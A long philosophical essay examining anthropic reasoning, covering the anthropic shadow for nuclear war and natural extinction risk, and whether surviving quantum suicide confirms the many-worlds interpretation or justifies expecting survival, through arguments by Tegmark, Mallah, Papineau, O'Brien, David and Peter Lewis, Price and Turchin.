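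Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow should expect it to have little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war, unless such a war would have killed nearly everyone. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post on mutually assured destruction, argues that peaceful histories are overrepresented only by the ratio of today's population to what it would have been after a war. If war would have halved today's population, people would underestimate the risk of war by a factor of at most 2. With an even chance of war, the factor would be 1.5, or about 1.1 if war would have reduced the population by only a fifth.

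The bias could be larger for a narrower group of observers. One commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war with a billion deaths would cut the number of people interested in anthropic reasoning to a tenth, because it would destroy universities and give survivors more urgent concerns. With an even chance of war, the bias would then be a factor of 5.5, but only if the reference class is limited to people who discuss the question. Jessica Taylor raises a related problem in the comments on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. People who count only observers living after the invention of nuclear weapons may learn nothing from surviving the last cold war but would learn from surviving the next one.

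Like Jack and Jill, a family of shopkeepers in Washington and a family in New Zealand know the same facts and should draw the same conclusion from the absence of nuclear war. Another commenter on the nuclear war post thinks the shopkeepers should infer less from it, because a war would probably have killed them. He compares the New Zealanders' testimony to that of a drug company that hides bad results, but the New Zealanders would have had no reason to hide a war.

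The chance of war also differs from the chance that a war would cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strict bound on natural risk. That no war followed is some evidence against Kennedy's odds, but almost no evidence about what fraction of wars would cause extinction.

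### Other species and smaller disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check whether their bounds on natural extinction risk are too optimistic by looking at the extinction rates and lifespans of other species. This evidence avoids the question of what our own survival shows, because the fate of most other species had little effect on whether humans would one day study them. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median lifespan of species in the human lineage is around 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are consistent with the bounds.

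Disasters too small to threaten humanity are useful for a similar reason, since our survival biases their observed rate very little. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once every 6 million. Lunar craters that geologists can date provide another check on such rates. There have been 18 mass extinctions of all sizes in the past 541 million years, an average of one per 30 million years. The paper also lists a rate for vacuum decay of less than once per billion years, but that figure is Tegmark and Bostrom's bound, so it is still subject to the dispute.

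Supervolcanoes are the hardest case. A recent estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, close to the strict bound on the rate of extinction from all natural causes. The two figures conflict only if such eruptions usually kill everyone, and the evidence from Toba suggests that they do not. Some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, although they average over decades and could miss a short one. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. If Toba had nearly wiped out humanity and our ancestors had survived by luck, other great apes should have suffered too. Most show no sign of a population collapse at that time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions.

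## Quantum suicide and whether survival confirms many worlds

In the estimates above, survival was evidence about how dangerous the world is. The quantum suicide thought experiment fixes the danger in advance and treats survival as possible evidence for many worlds. An observer repeatedly faces a quantum measurement with two equally weighted outcomes, one that kills her at once and one that does nothing. If each measurement has a single outcome, she will almost certainly die within a few rounds. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, there will always be a branch in which she is alive and remembers only harmless results. Some physicists and philosophers conclude that anyone who survived a long run would have learned that many worlds is true. Whether she should have expected to survive is a separate question.

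### From Everett to Tegmark

Several people seem to have come up with the thought experiment independently. Mallah reports that Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957, believed in quantum immortality, possibly from the start, but did not publicise the idea. Mallah thinks the physicist Euan Squires may have been the first to mention the experiment in print, in a 1986 book. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a version soon afterwards. Tegmark (1997) made the idea widely known in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, which a physics journal published in 1998.

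Tegmark wanted an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from its rivals. The leading interpretations share one method for calculating what an experimenter will see, so they had agreed about every experiment performed until then. The method converts the quantum state into probabilities when the experimenter becomes aware of the result. Tegmark argues that it fails when one outcome leaves no experimenter alive to be aware of the result. If many worlds is true, exactly one observer has experiences both before and after the measurement, and Tegmark infers that she is certain to perceive the harmless outcome.

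On Tegmark's account, someone who survives *n* rounds can reject collapse interpretations, in which a measurement leaves only one outcome, at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5^*n*, or about 99.9% after ten rounds. Like the confidence levels based on the Earth's formation date, this figure is not the probability that many worlds is true. It also doesn't account for how probable the observation is if many worlds is true. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) summarises Tegmark as claiming that many worlds is testable "at least for one observer".

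### Why ordinary deaths do not qualify

Tegmark posted three conditions for quantum suicide on his website, which Bruce reproduces in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004). The trigger must be a quantum event, so that the observer enters a superposition of dead and alive. She must die, or at least lose consciousness, before she can become aware of the outcome. Death must also be virtually certain, with almost no chance of mere injury. Tegmark adds that most accidents and common causes of death clearly fail at least one of these conditions.

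His inference needs all three conditions. If the trigger is not a quantum event, the observer may die in every branch. If death is delayed, two observers exist for a while, and one of them may learn that she is about to die. If injury is likely, the observer survives with serious injuries in many branches.

Bruce doubts that the first condition excludes much, because chaotic processes quickly magnify tiny quantum differences. He thinks almost any honest source of random numbers would meet it. Ordinary deaths still fail the other two conditions. Illness and old age usually reduce awareness gradually, and Bruce reports that Tegmark finds this comforting. Even if Tegmark cannot enter a branch where he is absent, he can enter one where his thought and memory are declining, so he is confident that he can fade away gently. Someone who has reached ninety or survived a car crash has therefore not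 carried out Tegmark's experiment.

A survivor who had met all three conditions would still have to consider whether the danger was ever real. Tegmark's experimenter checks this from time to time, but no check is perfect. Suppose she is 99% sure the danger is real. In a single world, her chance of surviving ten rounds is then 0.01 + 0.99/1024, or about 1.1%, and most of that comes from the possibility that there was no danger. Even by Tegmark's reasoning, her survival would favour many worlds by about 91 to 1 instead of 1024 to 1, and further rounds could never raise the odds above 100 to 1.

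### Three descriptions of the same survival

Now suppose the danger is certainly real, and the observer starts with even odds between many worlds and a single world. She survives ten rounds. What she should conclude depends on how she describes her evidence.

| What she takes as evidence | Probability in a single world | Probability in many worlds | Resulting probability of many worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
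| Someone survives | 1/1024 | 1 | 1024/1025 |
| "I am the one who survives", weighted by branch | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 1/2 |
| Nothing, because she assumes survival under both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, many worlds guarantees a survivor, so her survival strongly favors it. In the second row, she assigns her survival a probability equal to the weight of the branch in which it happens. That weight equals the chance of surviving in a single world, so her survival does not change the odds.

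The third row is within-hypothesis conditioning. The usual slogan, that nobody can observe her own death, leads to this row and not to the first. To get 1024/1025, she has to treat survival as guaranteed in many worlds but as a 1-in-1024 chance in a single world. The slogan does not justify that difference, though the description "someone survives" does if it is the right description of what she knows.

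Ordinary measurements give a reason to doubt that survival confirms many worlds. Suppose a physicist measures ten harmless quantum events and gets one of 1,024 equally likely sequences of results. If there are many worlds, somebody was certain to get that sequence, while in a single world it had a 1 in 1,024 chance. If "someone sees this sequence" were her evidence, it would favour many worlds by 1,024 to 1, whatever the results were. Philosophers of physics have long worried about this kind of automatic confirmation. Tegmark accepts that ordinary experiments cannot distinguish between the interpretations, so his argument works only if death changes what counts as evidence.

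Mallah argues by counting people that surviving quantum suicide is not evidence for or against many worlds. Suppose that 200 people out of 10 billion go through one round, and about 100 survive. The chance that a given person is one of those survivors is about 100 in 10 billion, whether the other outcomes happened on other branches or not at all.

Mallah allows one exception: if the only observer who ever existed survived many rounds and lived for a long time afterwards, she would have evidence for many worlds. He gives no figures for this, but counting moments of experience, as he does elsewhere in the paper, shows why the long life matters. Suppose she would live as long after ten rounds as before them. In a single world, she has a 1/1024 chance of surviving, and half her moments would then come afterwards, so a random moment has a 1/2048 chance of being a late one. In many worlds, the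 late moments have 1/1024 of the weight of the early ones, so the chance is 1/1025. The evidence therefore favours many worlds by only about 2 to 1. If she would live nine times as long afterwards as before, the ratio rises to about 10 to 1.

This is the self-sampling assumption applied to moments, and its result depends on the reference class, as the anthropic shadow does. Adding billions of people whose lives were never at stake to that class makes the two chances almost equal. Under the self-indication assumption, even a lone observer's survival does not confirm many worlds, because the expected weight of survivors is 1/1024 under both interpretations.

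### "This universe" and this survivor

The best-known argument for the second row comes from the philosopher David Papineau. His *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004) defends the view that many worlds contains a coherent account of probability, and O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) restates what that paper implies about survival. Suppose I measure a particle's spin, which can be up or down, and find that it is up. If many worlds is true, some version of me was certain to see "up". But my result does not confirm many worlds, because nothing guaranteed that I would be that version. Likewise, a survivor learns that there is a survivor and that she is the one. The second fact is no more likely in many worlds than in a single world, and she discards it if she reasons only from the first.

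O'Brien points out that this argument has the same structure as a well-known objection to explaining fine-tuning by many universes. On that explanation, if there are enough universes with different physical constants, some will permit life by chance, and observers can find themselves only in those. White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, thinks this explanation is a mistake because our evidence is that *this* universe permits life, and the existence of other universes does not make that more likely. Friederich quotes White's insistence on "this one—the only one that we have observed".

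*Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* traces this charge, which philosophers call the inverse gambler's fallacy, to Ian Hacking in 1987. In the standard example, a visitor walks into a casino, sees a double six and infers that the dice have been rolling all night. Earlier rolls would make it more likely that someone had thrown a double six at some point, but they would not affect the roll he saw.

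White's opponents answer that our situation differs from the visitor's. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that the conclusion depends on the procedure that selects a universe for observation, and that the support for many universes remains after accounting for that procedure. The example of marbles drawn from boxes showed why procedures matter. If the casino fetched the visitor only when a double six came up, he would have good reason to think there had been many rolls. O'Brien finds little agreement about whether White is right.

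O'Brien thinks Papineau's argument and White's are either both sound or both unsound, so anyone who uses Papineau's must also give up anthropic explanations of fine-tuning. He sees this as a drawback, because many supporters of many worlds would prefer to keep those explanations. In one such explanation, a quantum process set the physical constants, so they differ from branch to branch, and we are necessarily on a branch that permits life. O'Brien cites remarks in which the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher of physics David Wallace and Papineau himself treat such explanations as viable.

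Mallah can avoid this consequence because of how he counts observers. If a single universe had the wrong constants, there would be no observers, whereas an unlucky run of quantum suicide leaves billions of other people alive. Mallah therefore accepts fine-tuning as evidence for many universes but rejects survival as evidence for many worlds. His position has the usual problems of choosing a reference class, but it is consistent, so it is possible to accept one argument and reject the other. The difference between the two cases shrinks if the quantum event threatens everyone. Vacuum decay, O'Brien's main example, could put humanity as a whole close to the position of Mallah's lone observer, unless there are observers elsewhere.

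### What "I am the survivor" adds

O'Brien's other objection is that Papineau needs "I am the survivor" to mean more than "there is a survivor", which O'Brien thinks requires a disputed account of personal identity.

Philosophers disagree about which successor is the original person when a measurement splits her in two. Derek Parfit held that there is no further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones, and that what matters is psychological continuity, which both successors have. On Theodore Sider's similar view, "I" refers to a person at a moment, and both successors are her future selves. O'Brien applies these views to a measurement that kills on one branch. Afterwards, "I" can refer only to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology. The only evidence left is that there is a survivor, which is the first row of the table.

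An ordinary measurement is different on this account because another successor saw "down", so finding that I saw "up" tells me which of the two I am. O'Brien can therefore say that death makes a difference without saying that every quantum measurement confirms many worlds.

Papineau's argument is stronger under David Lewis's account of splitting. Lewis held that two people were there all along, exactly alike until the measurement separated them. A survivor then learns which of the two she was. But this requires something to distinguish two people who share every physical and psychological feature. Carroll dismisses such a thing as "some mystical essence", and Wallace suspects that there may be no fact about whether Lewis's account is correct. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau value many worlds partly because it adds so little to physics, and O'Brien thinks they should be reluctant to add essences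 of persons. He considers this a drawback but still finds Papineau's position "tenable", particularly for those who accept Lewis's account.

The reply is weakest where it depends on death being instantaneous. Suppose the outcome of each measurement takes effect a minute later. During that minute, each branch contains a living observer who does not know which branch she is on. If she is still alive afterwards, she learns something that was not a tautology, and her survival no longer confirms many worlds. Without the delay, O'Brien's argument implies that ten survivals favour many worlds by 1024 to 1. It is hard to see why a pause in which she noticed nothing should matter so much.

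O'Brien calls the objection from delay powerful, but replies that there may be no definite fact about whether the observer has already branched. For example, suppose vacuum decay began five billion light years away and is about to reach us. If branching happens everywhere at once, we have been on a doomed branch for billions of years, but if it spreads no faster than light, it arrives with the decay. O'Brien cites Carroll and Charles Sebens for the view that neither description is uniquely correct, and he limits his argument to cases without a delay, treating branching as local. But if both descriptions are equally good, the survivor's evidence for many worlds depends on which one she chooses.

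A supporter of many worlds can also reach the second row without mentioning persons. She can say that an observation supports a theory according to the weight the theory gives to branches where someone makes that observation. She already needs a rule of this kind to explain why the statistics of ordinary experiments support quantum mechanics. Ten survivals have a weight of 1/1024, whatever one thinks about identity. Someone could insist on first dividing by the total weight of the branches with a living observer, which turns 1/1024 into 1. Mallah regards that division as the source of the confusion, because it hides the fall in total weight. If the survivor divides in the same way for a single world, she gets the third row, where many worlds gains no support.

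### Why an onlooker sees no confirmation

An onlooker stays alive whatever happens, so he can see either outcome. In a single world, he has a 1/1024 chance of seeing the person at risk survive ten rounds. In many worlds, the branch in which he sees this has a weight of 1/1024, and he sees a death on branches with the other 1023/1024 of the weight. The forum post *draft holy bayesian multiverse batman* calculates that an onlooker's estimate of the probability that many worlds is true stays the same whatever happens to the person at risk.

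Tegmark accepts this. He notes that almost all versions of the assistant will see the experimenter die, and that the surviving experimenter could convince herself of many worlds but "can never convince anyone else". Wallace thinks the issue has no bearing on how well supported many worlds is, because quantum suicide remains only a thought experiment.

Even on the rare branch where the survivor and the onlooker meet afterwards, their disagreement is odd, because both saw the same ten results and know that only she was at risk. Yet on Tegmark's reading she should be 99.9% sure of many worlds, while he should still be at 50%. Sober's rule produced a similar split in the firing squad case, but there the person at risk was supposed to learn less than the spectator, not more.

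The survivor might say that she has extra evidence, "I am the survivor", which she cannot pass on to the onlooker. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill applies here. Both people know that she and the onlooker are alive on this branch. Given that shared knowledge, "I am the survivor" would favour many worlds only if it were more probable under many worlds than under a single world. O'Brien's appeal to tautology does not show that it is. If the sentence adds nothing to what they both know, it cannot give her a reason to believe in many worlds that he lacks.

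## Whether to expect survival and disregard the branches where one dies

Someone can deny that surviving quantum suicide would confirm many worlds and still wonder what to expect from the next round. If many worlds is true, she already knows that she will be alive on one branch and dead on another. But it remains unclear how much the branch where she is dead should count in her expectations and choices.

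Let *w* be a branch's weight and *u* the value she places on what happens there. The *all-branches rule* counts everything:

value of an option = sum of *w* × *u* over all branches

The *survivors-only rule* discards the branches on which she has no living successor. The weights of the others add up to W, which is less than one, so she divides by W to make them sum to one again:

value of an option = (sum of *w* × *u* over branches where she lives) ÷ W

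She can rescale her expectations in the same way. If the branches where she dies have half the total weight, an outcome that has a weight of 1/4 and in which she survives gets a probability of 1/2. Ranking options by the survivors-only rule is survival-conditioned choice applied to branches.

If she values death at *d*, the two rules are related as follows:

all-branches value = W × (survivors-only value) + (1 − W) × *d*

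The values match only if *d* equals the survivors-only value. Disregarding the branches where she dies therefore has the same effect as setting the value of death to the average value of the outcomes in which she lives, rather than to zero.

### The case for counting only survivors

Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, uses the survivors-only rule to challenge no-collapse quantum theories. He imagines an invitation to spend an hour in the box with the cat from Schrödinger's thought experiment. There is a 50% chance that a radioactive atom will decay, which would fill the box with poison. Anyone who declines risks a punishment that is nasty but not life-threatening.

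Suppose leaving the box unharmed is worth 1, death is worth 0, and declining is worth 0.9 on average because of the possible punishment. Getting in is then worth 0.5 under the all-branches rule, so you should decline, but 1 under the survivors-only rule, so you should get in. Lewis thought the many-minds interpretation, in which an observer has a successor for each outcome she could see, implied that you should get in, and he found this absurd. He meant the argument to cover many worlds too.

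He rescaled the probabilities because he thought the relevant ones were those for a particular observer. On his view, she should use the usual quantum probabilities if she has a successor for every outcome. If she has successors for only some outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes must be "renormalized until they sum to one".

David Lewis came to the same conclusion in a 2001 lecture, published after his death as *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* (2004). He argued that nobody should expect the experience of being dead at all, because there is no such experience, so the cat should ignore the branches where it dies and base its expectations on the others.

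The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces this view to a story Lewis read in about 1960, in which a company claimed to transport people by matter transmitter but actually made a duplicate at the destination and killed the original. Lewis did not think this very wicked, provided the original died without any unpleasantness. He said he would happily travel to Melbourne that way to avoid a 17-hour flight, and he wrote to Peter Lewis that "one surviving branch is good enough."

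He thought this was a reason to wish that theories of quantum mechanics without collapse were false, but not a reason to believe that they were.

### Surviving in a terrible state

David Lewis worried mainly that someone who cannot die can still be hurt. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (Lenart, 2019) describes the future Lewis feared as one in which a person is crippled, lonely and deathly ill, but never dead.

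Suppose an accident has the following outcomes:

| Outcome | Branch weight | Probability after discarding death |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.999 | none |
| Injury | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| No harm | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Someone who counts all the branches expects to die and thinks the chance of injury is less than one in a thousand. If they count only the branches where they survive, they expect to live, but they are injured in nine-tenths of those branches, by weight.

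If the injury is as much worse than death as healthy life is better, its value is −1. The accident then scores −0.0008 under the all-branches rule and −0.8 under the survivors-only rule, compared with 1 for avoiding it. A believer in quantum immortality therefore has even more reason than other people to avoid the accident. The danger also accumulates, so only one in a thousand survivors, by weight, will be unharmed after three such accidents, assuming that injuries are permanent and do not affect the chance of surviving later accidents.

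*Forever and Again* (Turchin 2018) reports a more comforting answer from the philosopher István Aranyosi, who argues that immortality would require continued consciousness, not just continued life. A person should then also discard the branches on which she is alive but will never wake up. In the example, if eight in nine of the injured are permanently unconscious, the remaining weight is split equally between injury and no harm. Aranyosi adds that severe brain damage reduces the ability to suffer. But Turchin points out that cancer, depression and whole-body paralysis can cause prolonged suffering without affecting consciousness.

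Lenart thinks Lewis's problem is about which future people count as the same person. He approaches it by combining Lewis's idea that people are extended through time with Robert Nozick's theory that a person survives as whoever most closely continues her.

None of this shows that the survivors-only rule is wrong. Lewis accepted the argument for the rule, and his warning shows only that this kind of immortality could be dreadful.

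### From "no experience of death" to certain survival

Nobody will experience being dead, but this does not imply that anyone should be certain of having further experiences. The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) suggests that a person can have a negative expectation, that is, not expect any further experiences. Before a coin toss that has an even chance of killing her in a single world, she can assign probability 1/2 to having more experiences and 1/2 to having none. The probabilities of the experiences she might have then sum to 1/2, and the impossibility of experiencing death does not require her to double them.

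Wallace makes a similar objection in a 2012 book, which O'Brien discusses. If the impossibility of experiencing oblivion were a reason not to expect death, it would be just as good a reason in a single world, and hardly anyone thinks it is. O'Brien replies that Wallace leaves out what is special about many worlds, namely that someone will survive on another branch. On Parfit's view, that survivor preserves everything that matters about being the same person. The person before the measurement has one successor instead of two, but her stream of experience does not end.

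Wallace's objection shows an error in the usual slogan, but O'Brien's reply gives a different argument for the same conclusion. That argument depends on the claim that a single psychologically continuous successor is enough, however small the weight of its branch. David Lewis relied on this claim when he said one surviving branch was good enough.

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), Papineau's main objection to Peter Lewis is that Lewis rescales the probabilities too early. After the hour in the box, the survivor can be certain that she survived, because she now knows which branch she is on. But before she gets in, her branch leads to death with probability 1/2, and her beliefs should match that.

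This objection is decisive if the only reason for expecting survival is that the survivor will later be sure of it. A lottery winner is sure that she won, but that doesn't mean she should have expected to. O'Brien answers that the objection assumes there are objective probabilities before the measurement. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, and physics supplies only the weights of the branches. The disagreement is about how to turn those weights into expectations, so Papineau cannot settle it by calling the weight of the surviving branch the probability of survival.

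O'Brien thinks Papineau could answer this reply by saying that the person is already on one branch or the other before the measurement and does not know which. David Lewis's account of splitting implies this, because it holds that two people exist even before the split. One of them is going to die, and neither knows whether she is the one. Lewis's account of persons therefore seems to give each of them a reason to fear death that his argument about expectations does not allow.

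Papineau also considers whether there might be no branch on which she is dead. In some versions of the many-minds interpretation, the quantum state divides into definite branches only when minds experience it. If so, she would have no fatal branch to discard, and the two rules would agree. Bystanders could still make the fatal branch definite, but the theory would imply that there is no danger in an action that would probably kill every conscious being. In most versions of many worlds, physical processes produce the branches whether or not anyone observes them, and Peter Lewis intended his argument to apply to those versions.

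### Delayed deaths and borderline survivors

The survivors-only rule must specify who has a living successor, and when. Suppose the poison takes an hour to act after the quantum event. Halfway through that hour there are two living successors, and neither knows whether she has been exposed. Mallah argues that someone in that position should match her confidence in each result to the share of her consciousness that will see it. She should therefore give death a probability of 1/2.

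If she applies the survivors-only rule before the event, her answer depends on which later time she considers. She should give a probability of 1/2 to being on the poisoned branch half an hour after the event, but she should be certain of being on the other branch two hours after it. A plan she makes before the event may look like a mistake to her once she has branched.

This is a serious error for anyone who uses the rule to predict the outcome of an ordinary accident or illness, since nearly all real deaths involve some delay. O'Brien, who limits his argument to cases without a delay, suggests that the successor's discovery of the result might count as the measurement, so that from her point of view she does not branch until she looks. That might save the rule in some cases, but then the survival of someone poisoned without knowing it would depend on how one describes her branching.

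Death and survival can be hard to distinguish even without a delay. Suppose the injuries in the accident example are mild, and life with them is worth half as much as healthy life. Suppose also that the branches that were fatal before, with a weight of 0.999, retain awareness so faint that it is worth no more than death. Since those branches now contain a living successor, the survivors-only value is 0.00055. If that awareness disappears, the value rises to 0.55. Losing something worthless makes the accident a thousand times better by the survivors-only measure, while the all-branches value is 0.00055 in both cases.

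A defender of the rule could avoid this jump by counting successors in proportion to how conscious they are. The value would then rise gradually as the dying successor's awareness faded. But she would be accepting that the amount of consciousness on a branch affects how much the branch counts, which makes it harder to explain why the total amount of consciousness does not matter.

### The conflict with the Born rule

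Supporters of many worlds need a reason to treat branch weights as probabilities. The physicist David Deutsch proposed one based on decision theory, and Wallace developed it. Price (2008) explains the argument in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. In ordinary decision theory, an agent does not know which of several states the world is in. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she can always be described as maximising an average of utilities weighted by probabilities. Deutsch replaced the possible states with the branches that a measurement will produce, and the consequences with what happens to the agent's successors. He then argued that a rational agent must use the branch weights as her probabilities.

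Expecting certain survival conflicts with the Born rule, under which an outcome's probability depends only on its own squared amplitude. If a harmless outcome has a squared amplitude of 1/2 and the other outcome costs the observer ten dollars, she should give the harmless one a probability of 1/2. If the other outcome kills her instead, counting only the branches where she survives raises this probability to 1, although nothing about the harmless branch has changed.

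*Can Many-Worlds Survive a Quantum Doomsday* (Bevers 2011) argues that if many worlds makes different predictions about survival, the Born rule must be invalid in many worlds generally. It also presents quantum suicide as a counterexample to the decision-theoretic derivations of the rule. Everyday experience could not show whether the rule holds, because the correction is usually tiny. A one-in-a-million risk of death would raise the probability of every other outcome by only about one part in a million. But a supporter of many worlds who relies on a derivation that covers all measurements cannot make an exception for fatal ones.

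O'Brien replies that the derivation can't settle the dispute because it takes the list of rewards and losses as given. Deutsch and Wallace show how to weigh such a list, but someone who expects to survive denies that her own death belongs on it, at least when she considers only her own experiences. This reply avoids the contradiction by limiting the derivation to cases where she has a living successor in every branch. Someone who expects to survive then needs another argument for how to weigh branches when one of them is fatal.

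Price gives a reason to doubt that decision theory requires a person to disregard the branches where she dies. He imagines creatures so short-lived that all their decisions are like deathbed decisions. They can still prefer some futures to others and choose accordingly, although they will not live to see any of them. An outcome can therefore matter to a person's decision even if she has no successor in it. But Price also doubts that the theory requires her to count every branch by its Born weight, because rationality constrains how people act on their preferences, not what they prefer.

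### What a person may care about

One possible reason for discarding fatal branches is that only experiences have value, so a branch without experiences is neither good nor bad. Papineau rejects the premise, since he could reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death even if nobody will ever see it. He also points out that the conclusion would not follow, because if a future is good because it contains a person's experiences, one that lacks them is worse by comparison. If death is valued at zero under the all-branches rule, getting into the cat's box has a value of 0.5, which is less than the 0.9 for declining. If an absence of experience were a reason to ignore death, it would be a reason even if there were only one world.

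O'Brien accepts that this is a bad argument for immortality. He proposes that a person apply the survivors-only rule only to value that comes from her own experiences. Her concern for her family, or for a garden, would still extend to every branch. This narrower rule avoids the garden example, but it doesn't follow from the view that an absence of experience is worth nothing alone. She must also prefer a high average quality of experience to a larger amount of it.

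Carroll appeals to a different preference in *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), as O'Brien recounts. Many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, apart from the grief it would cause others. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the branch where they die is as real as the one where they survive, so they have reason to avoid it. This is a good reason for anyone who shares the preference, but it does not show that someone without it is mistaken.

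Carroll also argues that one successor's gain does not compensate another for a loss. If you lose a dollar on an even bet, you have little reason to be pleased that another version of you has won a million. That is plausible after the bet, when the two versions are different people. But before the bet, almost anyone would risk a dollar for an even chance of a million, and supporters of many worlds want to endorse that choice. If gains could never offset losses, the argument would count against ordinary gambles as well as fatal ones.

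Mallah's objection concerns the amount of a person's consciousness, which he calls its measure. He defines the *effective probability* of an outcome as the measure of people who see it divided by the total measure at that time. In ordinary experiments the total does not change, so an outcome's effective probability is proportional to its measure. In quantum suicide the total shrinks with each round. After ten rounds it has fallen to 1/1024 of what it was, but the effective probability of being alive is still 1, because only living people are counted. According to Mallah, people who expect to survive have confused measure with effective probability.

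Mallah asks us to suppose that the gunshots do not kill at once, so that the unlucky successors bleed to death over several minutes. Taking part then seems obviously a bad idea. The survivors gain nothing when the others die, because consciousness does not jump into them from the dead. If the shots kill instantly, the survivors end up in exactly the same physical state. Mallah concludes that they are no better off than in the slower case, and that both cases are bad because of the loss of consciousness.

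The comparison also reveals a weakness in David Lewis's story about travel to Melbourne. The company makes an additional person before it kills the original, so one traveller leaves and one arrives. Mallah agrees that a person would have nothing to fear from vanishing while a copy appeared elsewhere. A quantum measurement divides the existing weight rather than making an additional person in this sense, so if one outcome is fatal, half of that weight is lost. Someone could therefore reasonably use the company's machine but refuse to get into the cat's box.

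A believer in quantum immortality might deny that the amount of her consciousness can fall while any of it remains. Mallah replies that quantum theory gives a tiny amplitude to almost any arrangement of particles, so even shortly after the Big Bang there was some amplitude for one that matched her brain. If amounts made no difference over time, she would have no reason to think that she was born in the usual way billions of years later.

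That is a good argument that amounts matter to what people should believe about themselves, but it does not show that a person must care how much of her there is. She could accept all of Mallah's figures and want her experiences to be good wherever she has them, yet not mind if their total measure falls to a thousandth of what it was. Price similarly describes quantum Russian roulette as trading "quantity" for "quality", and lists it among the choices that might appeal to someone thinking about her successors' welfare.

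Price also describes a principle that would rule the trade out for many people. He imagines losing a leg to a shark and learning that surgeons can replace it by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy. The copy will also have only one leg, so it will wake up in another ward with none. Price is unhappy about gaining a leg by taking this person's, and would not feel better if the other ward were on a branch with very low weight. Someone who feels the same way could refuse to harm one successor to benefit another, whatever their weights. They would then have a reason to reject quantum roulette even if the survivor's prize were large enough to satisfy the all-branches rule.

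O'Brien thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions. The first is what a person should expect to happen, which the Born rule answers, including when the event is her death. The second is in which future she should expect to find herself. He reads this as a conditional question: given that she will have successors, what should they expect to experience? Branches without successors are irrelevant to it. He compares it to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child, where your income in futures without a child does not affect the answer.

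The comparison helps to explain why rescaling is sometimes right. Someone packing for a dangerous journey can ask what she will need if she survives, and ignore the outcomes in which she needs nothing. But answering the question about the child's home isn't enough to decide whether to have a child, because you would also need to think about life without one. Likewise, if getting into the box affects how many successors a person will have, or their weight, she can't decide whether to get in just by considering what they will experience. An answer that assumes survival can guide her choice only if she also doesn't care about that effect.

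O'Brien recognises that the dispute is therefore about values. He argues that anyone who calls this indifference irrational must add a rule about what people should value, and that physics does not supply one. He thinks those who value the many-worlds interpretation for its simplicity should be as reluctant to add this rule as to add essences of persons. Wallace does not claim to have a conclusive argument against expecting survival. Without one, O'Brien prefers the attitude that people could live with, and he uses a story about dangerous fusion reactors to argue that they would come to expect survival.

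He is right that indifference to one's own measure involves no mistake in physics or logic, provided it does not rest on the arguments that Wallace and Papineau refuted. But the many-worlds theory does not give anyone a reason to become indifferent. A person who wanted to go on living before she heard of the theory, and who cared how likely she was to do so, can keep that preference by caring about the weight of the branches on which she lives.

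### Immortality in a very large universe

Turchin defends a broader claim, multiverse immortality, which does not require quantum branching. If the universe is large and varied enough, any dying person will have an exact copy somewhere who survives. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, so each should recur in an infinite universe with enough variety. Turchin cites an estimate by Tegmark that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away. He defines immortality as having no last moment of experience, so that every moment has a later one that continues it.

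Besides a large universe, the claim requires what he calls a copy-friendly view of identity, on which any exact copy of a person is that person. Quantum immortality can rest on a weaker assumption about identity. A survivor on another branch developed from the person before the measurement, so she might count as the same person even if identity requires a causal connection. A copy in a distant region has no such connection to the person who dies here.

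Mallah uses almost the same scenario to argue for the opposite conclusion. In his version, people on many similar planets play Russian roulette with ordinary revolvers, and half of them die. Each player's choice affects only the future person on her own planet. The distant survivors would have existed whether or not she played, so their survival is not a benefit of playing. If she values the life her choice puts at risk, the game is as foolish as it would be on a single planet. On Turchin's view, she might reply that the distant copy is enough for her, but she would again be stating a preference rather than a discovery about her chances.

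Turchin has two answers to the objection that a dying person's measure declines. The first is that she forgets things as she dies, and so becomes identical to other people who differed from her only in what she has forgotten. If two women have the same memories except that one remembers a green cup and the other a yellow one, and both forget the cup, he says they become the same person, with twice the measure. Losing a thousand bits of memory would multiply a person's measure by about 10^300, enough to make up for a thousand rounds of quantum suicide.

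He admits that this has the absurd implication that people could increase their measure by hitting themselves on the head with a stone. He thinks the absurdity counts against multiplying the value of an outcome by its measure. A better explanation of the absurdity is that the merger adds nobody. Both women were alive before they forgot the cup, and the total amount of consciousness is the same afterwards. Someone who counts everyone concerned will see no gain from forgetting but a loss from each death.

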